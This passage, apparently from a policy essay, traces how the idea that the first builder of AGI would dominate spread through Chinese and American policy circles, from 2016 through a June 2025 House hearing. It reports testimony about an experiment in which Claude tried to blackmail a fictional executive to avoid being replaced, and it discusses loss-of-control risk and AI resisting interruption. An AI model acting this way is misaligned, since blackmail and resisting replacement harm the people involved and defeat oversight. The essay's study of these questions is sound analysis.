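Sytsma's model covers only economic growth and deliberately leaves out loss of control. Loss of control would reduce the builder's power, and political upheaval at home could do the same, so a country could win the technical race and end up weaker. CNAS also doubts that AGI will arrive at a single observable moment. If it doesn't, a government might not recognize a decisive lead in time to use it.

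*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of essays commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. In one of them, James Fearon argues that AGI will not free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A disarming first strike would have to find and destroy nearly every weapon, and the attacker could never rehearse it under real conditions. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. A perfect missile defence would face similar problems. So a state with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

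North Korea is a rough test of this. The American economy is well over a hundred times the size of North Korea's, and the United States has not been able to disarm it. Someone who believes in a decisive prize can answer that a superintelligence might invent new ways to find submarines, which even a very large ordinary economy doesn't do. Fearon's reply is mostly about complexity and the lack of testing, and greater intelligence doesn't obviously remove either. His argument seems strong against a lead of a few years and weaker against a longer one. He worries more that AGI will help small groups build biological and chemical weapons, which would spread destructive power more widely.

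In the same collection, Karl Mueller distinguishes what AGI can do from what national leaders believe it can do. A government that thinks its rival is about to escape nuclear retaliation may attack first, even if Fearon is right that the escape is impossible. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, gives a similar warning there. The leading country would then face sabotage or war while its advantage was still small, and might lose that advantage before finding out whether it could have lasted.

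## Did governments need anyone to tell them that AI mattered?

Governments began to pay serious attention to AI around 2016. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) traces mentions of AI in the documents of the G7, a group of large, rich democracies. The French president François Mitterrand used the term in a 1982 address, but it then almost disappeared until 2016, when the members declared their support for research on new technologies such as AI and robotics. A year later their ministers wrote that AI could "bring immense benefits to our economies and societies", and in 2018 the G7 focused on growth, trust and adoption.

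The timing alone proves little. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the same year the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end the human race, and the G7's renewed interest came two years later. But investment in AI was also booming in those years, and in March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat one of the world's best Go players. The reasons officials gave are better evidence of why they acted than the order of events. The best test is a case where people worried about superintelligence had influence with a government.

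### The White House heard the warnings

In May 2016 the White House science office announced a series of workshops on AI, one on safety and control, and asked the public for advice. Bostrom's institute at Oxford replied, as did OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group co-founded by Yudkowsky that works on the dangers of superintelligence. In the extracts collected in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), all three asked for more work on making AI safe. Bostrom's institute, for example, wanted research on how to stop a learning system from resisting when people interrupt it. None of the three argued in these extracts that whoever built AGI first would dominate everyone else. Other respondents wanted the government to ignore the subject. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged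 in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".

In October a committee of the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) published the government's conclusions in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The committee explained the intelligence explosion and the fear that humans might lose control or die out, but judged that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the best near-term policy was almost exactly the same whether or not the worries were right. President Obama told *Wired* that he had asked his national security team to worry more about nearer threats.

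The people who warned about AI had some influence, as the committee recommended investing in research on longer-term capabilities. But most of the administration's work on AI had other motives. It published a plan for federal research funding alongside the report and promised a study of automation and jobs. The committee discussed superintelligence only as a risk of losing control, and never discussed which country might build it first. An official who read those passages would have learned one premise of the decisive-prize argument, that AI might rapidly improve itself, and a strong objection to another, that the builder would stay in control.

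### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

A popular account credits Go with alerting the Chinese government to the importance of AI. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat China's Ke Jie, then the world's best player, in a match that the investor Kai-Fu Lee describes in TVO's *China's Sputnik moment*. On 20 July the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Two unnamed professors who had advised the government said that the Go defeats played a role, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by Quartz.

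They may well have, but Chinese AI policy began before the defeats. Hannas and Chang (2021), in *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, date the first mention of AI in a Chinese ministry notice to July 2015. A three-year AI plan of May 2016 carried out a 2015 guideline on spreading the internet through industry. The plan was meant to "cultivate new momentum for economic development", according to a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (*"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*). The State Council finished the 2017 plan on 8 July, six weeks after Ke Jie lost, which is little time to draft targets for the next thirteen years.

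AlphaGo's earlier win, over the South Korean master Lee Sedol in March 2016, is a more plausible prompt. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) cites it. Pan Yunhe was a former executive vice president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and CSET lists him as chief of the strategic advisory committee for the new plan. He began his case with money, noting that technology giants such as Google and Microsoft had bought about 140 AI start-ups since 2011 and that investment in the first half of 2016 exceeded the total for 2015. He then cited AlphaGo alongside Hawking's warnings.

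Pan knew of the warnings but wasn't persuaded. He wrote that machines might surpass people at specialised tasks, but that surpassing them in general intelligence was "unlikely to occur in the next 60 years". He still wanted a national programme, to help hospitals, factories and the more than 330 Chinese cities already building "intelligent city" projects.

AlphaGo suggests that believers in AGI played some part, because DeepMind's founders had set out to build AGI. But they got Beijing's attention by winning at Go, and Pan took the win as evidence that learning from large amounts of data worked. His next example was DeepMind's software for saving electricity in Google's data centres.

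The plan itself makes much the same case at greater length. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council calls AI "a new engine of economic development" and "a new focus of international competition". It calls for AI in farming, courts, elder care, traffic control and military command. By 2030, it aims for China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan and related industries worth ten times as much.

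The text does not mention AGI, superintelligence or AlphaGo, and it does not claim that the leader will stay ahead for good. Its closest phrases are about building a "first-mover advantage" and about combining people and machines so that learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". It calls for AI to remain "safe, reliable, and controllable", but the dangers it describes are mostly lost jobs, breaches of privacy and social instability.

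The plan also has little of the secrecy or sabotage that would suggest belief in a decisive prize. The State Council made open-source sharing one of the plan's four basic principles and invited foreign companies to set up research centres in China. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), by the plan's translators, treats it as mainly about domestic problems, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country. Rogier Creemers called it "not a moonshot" and compared it to a list for Santa. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster also saw a bureaucratic motive, since China's science ministry was losing influence and AI gave it a way to stay relevant.

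Hannas and Chang, writing in a journal of the US National Defense University, read "first-mover advantage" more darkly, as suggesting that a country could use an early lead in AI to get so far ahead that nobody else can compete. They stress how much of the plan concerns computing modelled on the brain, and they report a survey in which 74 per cent of Chinese AI scientists expected such research to lead to general AI. That is good evidence that Chinese scientists took AGI seriously as a goal, but it doesn't show that they expected the first country to reach it to dominate the others. "First-mover advantage" is also an everyday business term, and the State Council used it in a plan about industries, standards and exports. Hannas and Chang could be right about what some officials privately hoped, but the idea of a decisive prize comes from them rather than from the plan.

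By late 2018 the warnings had reached China's legislature as well. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018) is a lecture to the legislature's standing committee by Tan Tieniu, a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Tan described a "devil camp" that thinks AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons and might set off a third world war. He also summarised a report by researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere on malicious uses of AI. But he called it a misconception that robots will rule the world within thirty years, and said general AI was still in its starting phase. To show what was at stake, he cited a McKinsey forecast that AI would add 13 trillion dollars to economic activity by 2030. He spent more time on the danger of a bubble than on superintelligence, and complained that local governments and investors had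 rushed into AI after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

### Putin's lesson

Tan also repeated, without naming its author, a line that Vladimir Putin had made famous the year before. On 1 September 2017, Putin held an "open lesson" for the start of the Russian school year, which more than a million pupils were expected to watch online. His opening remarks, which appear in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), were about choosing a career and competing with countries that had more people and better technology. Later he told the pupils that the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world", as Meyer (2017) reported in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*.

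Putin's remark sounds more like the decisive-prize view than any other official statement from these years, but the rest of his answer sounds less like it. According to AAP's *Putin* (2017), he said it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, and he promised that Russia would share its knowledge. His example was a prediction about weapons, in which one side's drones destroy the other's and the loser has to surrender. A leader who expected AI to bring lasting world domination would hardly promise to share the technology, though such a promise is easy to make.

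News agencies made the remark sound more dramatic. Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017) begins with the claim that whoever "reaches a breakthrough" in AI will dominate the world. Putin's quoted words are about leading a field, and a country can lose its lead. The paraphrase instead describes a single event, which makes AI sound like a race with a definite end.

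It isn't clear where Putin got the idea. He also mentioned threats that are hard to predict, so he may have heard some of the public warnings. Elon Musk, the best-known person giving them, responded only after Putin spoke, as Big Think's *Putin Weighs in on Artificial Intelligence and Elon Musk Is Alarmed* recounts. Musk wrote that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war, which is probably where Tan's "devil camp" got the idea of a war.

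*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credits Putin with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. He gave speechwriters a slogan, but he spoke six weeks after China published its AI plan and almost a year after the White House published its AI report.

### Who argued for AI in Washington

American reporters treated China's plan as a challenge, and Axios published *China declares AI war with U.S.* (2017) within days of the plan's release. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to that year and names some of the people who spread them. Booz Allen, a consultancy and defence contractor, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* that described the contest as at least equal to the space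 race. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, argued to the Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, that American companies would "fall behind Chinese competitors" if Congress restricted work on technologies such as facial recognition.

Defence companies used the same argument to ask for money. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, and Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. Palantir won contracts worth up to 10 billion dollars in these years, and Scale AI won one worth 249 million dollars in 2022.

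Governments noticed AI with the help of plenty of advocates, many of whom had something to sell. In China, they included scientists and a ministry that stood to gain from a national programme. Few of these advocates were promoting AGI. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country able to "most rapidly and effectively integrate new technology into war-fighting wins". This is close to a military version of Jeffrey Ding's theory that the country that adopts a technology most widely gains the most from it.

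There was at least one exception. Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could match it. One official later concluded that the warning was "just being used as a sales pitch", and OpenAI doesn't seem to have got the money. American officials therefore heard the decisive-prize argument in the same year as China's plan.

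Transformer's article attacks the race narrative. The publication's main funder, Open Philanthropy, has long paid for work on catastrophic risks from AI, which could make Transformer more willing to blame industry. But the testimony and the contracts are public, and the article also describes Open Philanthropy's own influence on later policy.

The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about 800 million dollars for fiscal year 2021 to 1.8 billion for fiscal year 2024. The department sent Congress the earlier request in February 2020, before OpenAI introduced its language model GPT-3, and the later one in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, so part of the rise may reflect ChatGPT. The size of the request is more revealing than its growth, because 1.8 billion dollars was only about 0.2 per cent of the 842 billion that the department requested in total. The published figure probably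 misses some AI inside larger weapons programmes. Even so, it looks much more like the budget of a department that found AI useful than a crash programme for a weapon that would give one country global dominance.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in a 2018 defence bill. According to The Washington Times (2021), members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, which delivered its final report in March 2021. Booz Allen, which by then was arguing that AI had become a necessity, singled out the report's sentence "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era".

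NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* begins by saying that no historical comparison fits AI. AI is not a single breakthrough like a stealth bomber, it argues, and the "race for AI supremacy" is not like the race to the moon. Both remarks suggest that the commissioners did not expect one moment of victory. The summary adds that AI is "not even comparable to a general-purpose technology like electricity". This seems to mean that AI will spread even further than electricity, not that the general-purpose view is wrong, because the summary then borrows Thomas Edison's description of electricity as a "field of fields" that would reorganise the life of the world.

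The US National Security Commission on AI wrote that the United States "must win the AI competition" with China. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSCAI Final Report Prioritizes U.S. Global Competition, Conflict Preparation, and Enhanced Protection* (2021), a law firm's summary, describes the commission's task as helping the country prevail in an AI "arms race". But its proposals were largely about adopting AI. Digital Watch's *US National Security Commission on AI releases final report* describes a strategy to make the country "AI-ready by 2025". VentureBeat lists a Digital Service Academy among the proposals, along with a goal for intelligence agencies to fully automate many tasks by 2030. The commissioners also asked for more federal research money, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers, and a fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending.

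None of those proposals is a project to build AGI before China does. The Commission also recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, which fit either belief. AGI was a familiar idea there, since Jason Matheny, who worked at the Commission, had earlier researched existential risk at Bostrom's institute. In 2021 Schmidt's remedy was "more money, more talent, stronger leadership". Four years later his Special Competitive Studies Project asked for programmes in the style of the Manhattan Project.

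### A race without AGI

By 2021 the United States and China were competing over AI, and each had used the other's plans as a reason for its own. The State Council justified its 2017 plan partly by saying that the major developed countries had already made AI a national strategy. American contractors and commissioners then cited China's plan. In a lecture in Beijing, Tan listed American, French, Japanese and Russian programmes as proof that competition would become fiercer. Nobody had to believe in AGI to make these arguments, and the competition would probably have continued even if everyone who warned about superintelligence had stayed silent.

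Competition of this kind can do damage even though it has no point at which one side wins. Zuckerberg was using China as an argument against regulation in 2018, before many legislators had heard of AGI. Generals who expect AI to win battles may deploy it before it is reliable because they expect their rivals to do the same. Export controls can start a cycle of retaliation whatever the reasoning behind them.

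Race talk also changed the audience for later warnings. An official who had spent four years hearing that America must beat China at AI did not need persuading that there was a race, or that China was the opponent. Telling that official that AGI was near, and that the first country to build it might stay ahead for good, could therefore raise the stakes much faster than it would have in 2014.

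## How did the idea of AGI as a decisive prize reach Washington?

Nick Bostrom popularized the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014. In June 2025 a congressman told a House hearing that the first country to build superintelligence would set the rules for everyone else, and none of the witnesses disputed it. In the years between, AI companies, national security specialists and people worried about AI's dangers all brought the idea to Washington. Several of them belonged to more than one of these groups.

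*Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, observes that advocates of racing usually don't use Bostrom's phrase "decisive strategic advantage". Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, writes of "robust military superiority", and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes of a "decisive economic and military advantage".

### Seven years of indifference

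A company made the earliest known attempt to sell the idea to American officials. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked intelligence officials for money to match a supposed Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", which presented AGI as a goal that one country would reach first and that China was already pursuing. The story is second-hand, since Transformer takes it from the *New Yorker*, and China's published plan of that year set out a broad industrial policy, not a crash programme to build AGI. Altman had a commercial interest in making this case, but he also came from the community of people who worried about AI. OpenAI's founders had set it up partly out of worry about what AGI might do, and Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, gave it 30 million dollars.

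The pitch seems to have changed little since 2021, when a participant in an online discussion among people concerned about AI risk asked why governments were so calm about companies that openly said they were building AGI. A firm that announced a private nuclear arsenal would get a very different reception. Yet a firm far enough ahead in AGI might be able to break into weapons systems, dominate parts of the economy and stop anyone else from catching up. Officials could easily have learned about this, since Bostrom's book had been a bestseller and Elon Musk and Bill Gates had both discussed the subject publicly.

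The answers were that officials thought talk of AGI was marketing, that governments were incompetent, or that AGI would arrive too gradually for one company to dominate. Another person compared AGI with Mars colonies and fusion power, which companies had also promised without causing much alarm. The questioner guessed that official indifference could end quickly, especially in the United States.

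This was one group's impression, but its members wanted governments to pay attention and would probably have noticed if governments had. Seven years of public warnings had persuaded few officials that AGI was either a great danger or a great prize.

### The chip controls of October 2022

By then a few people who took AGI seriously had jobs in government. Jason Matheny, who had worked at Bostrom's institute and on the National Security Commission on AI, had founded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) with Open Philanthropy's money. He held senior technology posts in the White House in 2021 and 2022. Transformer, citing *WIRED*, traces the key work on export controls to a handful of people who overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, naming Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan.

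The Commerce Department announced the controls on 7 October 2022. They stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, and CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* calls them a landmark in US-China relations. According to CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*, the department's stated aims were to keep China from obtaining chips with military uses, building supercomputers and making advanced chips itself. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technologies but now wanted as large a lead as possible.

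A government could want all of this without believing in AGI, and ChatGPT came out only the following month. Transformer says that fear of AGI partly drove the Biden administration's policy of containment, but its evidence for the 2022 controls is mainly staff members' work histories. That is evidence that people familiar with the decisive-prize argument were in a position to shape the rule, but not that the argument was the reason for it. The National Security Commission on AI had recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment a year before the rule, in a report mostly about adopting AI.

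### Officials who came to expect AGI

The evidence is better for the two years after ChatGPT's release. According to Transformer, senior Biden officials grew increasingly concerned about AGI, and three ideas became popular in Washington policy circles: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. All three came from the literature on AI risk. Someone who held these ideas would see the chip controls as a way to stop China from reaching AGI first, whatever the original reason for the controls.

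Transformer lists several organisations that seem to have shaped this thinking, including Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, CSET and RAND, which Matheny had left the White House to run. Open Philanthropy funded CSET, RAND and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a critical study of claims about AGI, cites RAND's comparison of AGI with nuclear technology as an example of how security circles came to treat AGI as a possible tool of global dominance.

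It is harder to say how many officials accepted the whole argument. Amadori and colleagues quote an Axios account of private conversations in which Biden's top officials were "unusually blunt" that every decision aimed to stop China from beating the United States to "the AI punch". That is the reporters' summary, and it doesn't mention AGI. In his farewell address, which appears in the notes to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Biden said that America must lead the world in developing AI and that without safeguards AI could create new threats. Both points are compatible with seeing AI as a general-purpose technology or AGI as a decisive prize.

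Buchanan is the clearest case. In March 2025 the *New York Times* published Ezra Klein's interview with him under the title "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites the interview in an attack on the idea of a race to AGI. In late 2025 he looked back on the administration's strategy in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, arguing that technical understanding influences policy on chips and AI more than passion or lobbying does. Officials naturally prefer that explanation, and the people who supplied the technical understanding often had views about AGI. But he argued that a lead in computing power provides time rather than safety, which suggests he did not think reaching AGI first was enough.

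### Aschenbrenner's essay

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. At OpenAI he had worked on how to control superintelligent systems, until the company fired him, and he launched an investment fund alongside the essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The steps of his argument, which *Summary of Situational Awareness* lays out on the EA Forum, are roughly these:

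1. AGI is "strikingly plausible" by 2027.
2. AGI takes over AI research, and superintelligence follows about a year later.
3. Billions of automated scientists and engineers rush through decades of military progress.
4. Countries with superintelligence dominate countries without it.
5. China could still get there first, partly by stealing an American model, and its victory might make totalitarian rule permanent.

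Aschenbrenner concludes that American laboratories must guard their secrets far better and that the country must build enough power stations to supply them, which he thinks it can do with natural gas. He expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

For the fourth step he relies on the Gulf War of 1991. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and lost to opponents whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. He says that superintelligence would create a similar gap, so that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". The war shows what a large technological lead can do on a battlefield, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and James Fearon's case against a decisive advantage depends on them. The victory also fell far short of complete dominance, since Saddam Hussein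 stayed in power for another twelve years, though the coalition had chosen to stop before Baghdad.

The argument also depends on the builder staying in control of the AI. Aschenbrenner calls aligning superhuman AI a difficult problem that people can probably solve, and without that optimism his essay would be an argument for stopping development.

In a personal blog post, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the dated forecasts against events and found them more convincing on computing power and energy than on politics. For example, Aschenbrenner had expected Washington to tighten security, but it struck commercial deals and loosened export controls.

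Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the essay nonetheless reportedly had influence in American policy circles. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, the Manhattan Project idea entered the mainstream when the essay was published, after years of discussion in Silicon Valley.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In October 2024 Dario Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good that AI could do, in medicine for example. It also proposes a plan for world order, which he calls the "entente strategy" and credits to a draft from RAND. A coalition of democracies would build up its AI quickly, deny its rivals advanced chips, and use AI to gain military superiority. It would offer a share of the economic benefits to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. In Transformer's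 summary of the intended result, authoritarian states could become democracies and share in the benefits, or face a stronger army.

This is gentler than Aschenbrenner's version, because a group of countries holds the advantage and gives away much of the wealth. It still depends on a lead in AI becoming military power that no rival can match, so it belongs to the decisive-prize view. A Chinese official would read it as an offer to share the benefits if his government gave up power.

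Amodei helped found Anthropic with other researchers who left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them, and he has repeatedly warned that AI could cause a catastrophe. He has also called for tighter chip controls on the grounds that China "could surpass us economically and militarily". He could well believe all of this, but he also runs a company that competes with Chinese laboratories and could profit from his arguments.

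Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against building uncontrollable AI, attacked the strategy soon afterwards in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He wrote that others privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China". He thinks it would damage American security, mainly because nobody knows how to control AGI, so a race to build it would have no winner. He also reported that the strategy was gaining support among people who work on AI safety, in technology companies and in national security circles. Tegmark belongs to the safety community himself, so he had little reason to exaggerate the strategy's support there.

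### The commission's Manhattan Project

A month after Amodei's essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, published its annual report. Its top recommendation was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI.

Critics found almost no supporting evidence in the report. It was nearly 800 pages long but mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages about the recommendation. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but nothing in the report supported this claim. The commissioners defined AGI both as a system as good as people in every cognitive domain and as one that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second definition describes superintelligence. They also referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed.

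The mistakes about products don't show that the commissioners were wrong about the stakes. China might also have changed its policy in private, and an unclassified report could not have printed secret intelligence. But the commission exists to study China and had good reason to publish whatever evidence it could, so the absence of evidence in the report counts against Helberg's claim.

One critic compared the recommendation with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American hawks said that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. Better intelligence later found four Soviet missiles, at a time when the United States had dozens. Rendall and colleagues similarly compare today's technology lobbyists to earlier groups that had privileged information, stood to gain from a tougher policy and exaggerated foreign threats.

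The commission had no obvious ties to people worried about AI risk. Helberg advised Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, and later joined the Trump administration as an under secretary of state.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The strongest attack on a Manhattan Project for AGI came in March 2025 from three people who thought AGI would be a decisive strategic prize. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) brought together co-authors with unusually different backgrounds. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which in 2023 organised a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Eric Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang ran the defence contractor Scale AI.

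Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage that AI could give a state. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower rivals in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear them. They suggest that AI might find submarines in the open ocean, locate mobile missile launchers or make missile defence work, but they do not show how it would do so, and Fearon gives reasons to doubt each possibility.

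They think a monopoly could come from AI research done without people. Suppose one AI could do world-class research at 100 times human speed, and its owner ran 10,000 copies. Even if overall progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. The leader might then stay ahead for years or indefinitely. However, they think losing control would be "highly likely and the default" if anyone ran this process at full speed.

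Hendrycks and colleagues worry that leaders would risk losing control of AI anyway. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Officials who feared defeat by a rival might accept a 10 per cent or higher chance of losing control, over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

From there they propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on nuclear deterrence. They argue that a state close to superintelligence will either lose control of it, which endangers everybody, or keep control, which leaves its rivals at its mercy. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop it in either case, and they have the means, from secretly sabotaging a training run to bombing a data centre. A government that knows this should not try for a monopoly. They think this is already roughly the situation, and to keep it stable they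 want governments to agree on clear steps of escalation, let others see into their data centres, and build those centres far from cities.

On this reasoning, the commission's project would defeat itself. The argument assumes a compound in the American desert, visible to satellites and easy to attack, where many of the best researchers would have to be Chinese citizens. It also assumes that China would act before the project was finished.

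MAIM works only if rivals notice a dangerous project in time, and the Center for a New American Security doubts that AGI will arrive at a single observable moment. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that there is no easy way to decide what should trigger an attack. Governments may start a war over a false alarm if they set the trigger too low, or act too late to stop the leader if they set it too high. MAIM also depends on governments believing that a rival's superintelligence would threaten their survival, so anyone who promotes it as a way to prevent a race has to spread the decisive-prize view first.

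Two of the three had recently taken a different position. In January 2025 Schmidt's policy group asked for AGI programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project. The day after attending Trump's inauguration that month, Wang ran a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

### Who carried it?

| Carrier | Connection to work on AI risk | Money at stake |
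| --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | Led a company that began partly as a response to AI risk | Wanted billions in public funds |
| Jason Matheny | Researched existential risk at Bostrom's institute | No obvious commercial stake |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Worked on controlling superintelligence | Runs an investment fund |
| Dario Amodei | Left OpenAI with others whom its pace alarmed | Runs Anthropic, which competes with Chinese firms |
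| Jacob Helberg | None obvious | Advised the head of Palantir |
| Dan Hendrycks | Runs the Center for AI Safety | Less clear |
| Alexandr Wang | Co-wrote a strategy paper with Hendrycks | Ran Scale AI, a defence contractor |

Several critics mostly blame industry. Rendall and colleagues attribute much of the lobbying to technology companies. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that American-linked actors constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues quote him too, and Transformer's article draws on a paper he co-wrote with the article's author and its editor. The agreement among these three sources is therefore weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

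Transformer also discloses a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funds both Transformer and the Tarbell Center, where the journalist who wrote the article is a resident. The article blames Silicon Valley in its headline and mentions the foundation's role only in the middle, though it does name the foundation's grants and fellowships.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's forecasts, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that the people who warned AGI was near were badly wrong and did harm because others believed them. His complaint about accuracy looks weaker now that AI does a growing share of the leading companies' research, but the predictions could have done harm even if they turn out to be right.

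Both accounts are partly right. The AI-risk community supplied the concepts, and its funders paid some of the people who brought them to Washington. Companies and contractors did most of the lobbying, and some of the loudest had no interest in warnings about AI. Marc Andreessen, an investor who fought safety regulation, wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would win "global dominance". The people who turned the warning into a plan for racing were mostly hopeful about controlling AGI, and many of them had money at stake. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Tegmark, who were not hopeful about controlling it, opposed racing.

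### The hearing of June 2025

At *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a hearing held by the House Select Committee on the CCP on 25 June, speakers warned about losing control of AI and called for beating China, sometimes in the same speech. The chairman, John Moolenaar, opened by calling AI the space race of the 21st century. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, showed a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He said that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, and then that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe.

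Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told the members that the United States was in two races. One was for commercial dominance, which he described as ordinary great-power politics with new tools. The other was to superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time" because people might lose control of what they built. He wanted a classified programme to test for that danger, and narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close.

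Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that winning the race was necessary but not sufficient, and that safety mattered too. He expected very powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. He described an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced, and said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly. "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China," he said. He used this evidence that American AI could misbehave to argue that America should stay ahead, and asked for stronger chip controls and government testing.

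Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank, came closest to the general-purpose view. He described a long competition with uncertain boundaries and worried that Chinese commanders might start a war because they trusted AI too much.

The members drew different lessons from the witnesses' testimony. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted AI dominance pursued with the urgency of the Manhattan Project and said that "the first country to reach ASI", or artificial superintelligence, "will likely emerge as the superpower" of the century. Clark replied that the comparison was partly wrong, because private companies were building AI, but he agreed that the energy and computing power for it should be in the United States. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control and create an independent AI that the whole world would have to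 deal with. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted something like a Geneva Convention for AI and also said that America had to win.

Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, noticed the overlap among those who had brought the idea to Washington. She pointed out that members of Anthropic's team had held influential roles at Open Philanthropy and in the Biden administration, and asked how the company handled conflicts of interest. Clark answered that its goal was to win the race and make technology that people could rely on.

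Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* welcomed the hearing because lawmakers showed an understanding that would have been "unthinkable just months ago" and discussed safety seriously alongside beating China. But at least one of them took a warning about superintelligence as a reason to race. Beall had said that the world could face a crisis if any nation, particularly a hostile one, built superintelligence. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, restated this as a warning that losing the race could trigger a global crisis. He said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members" and concluded, "We have got to win."

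Johnson then asked whether getting safety right would slow the country down. Clark said he saw no such trade-off so far, because safer products would sell better, as cars with airbags do. Johnson said he wanted to believe him. He then asked Mahnken whether too much attention to safety could slow the country down, and Mahnken said, "Absolutely."

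## Which belief do Washington and Beijing act on now?

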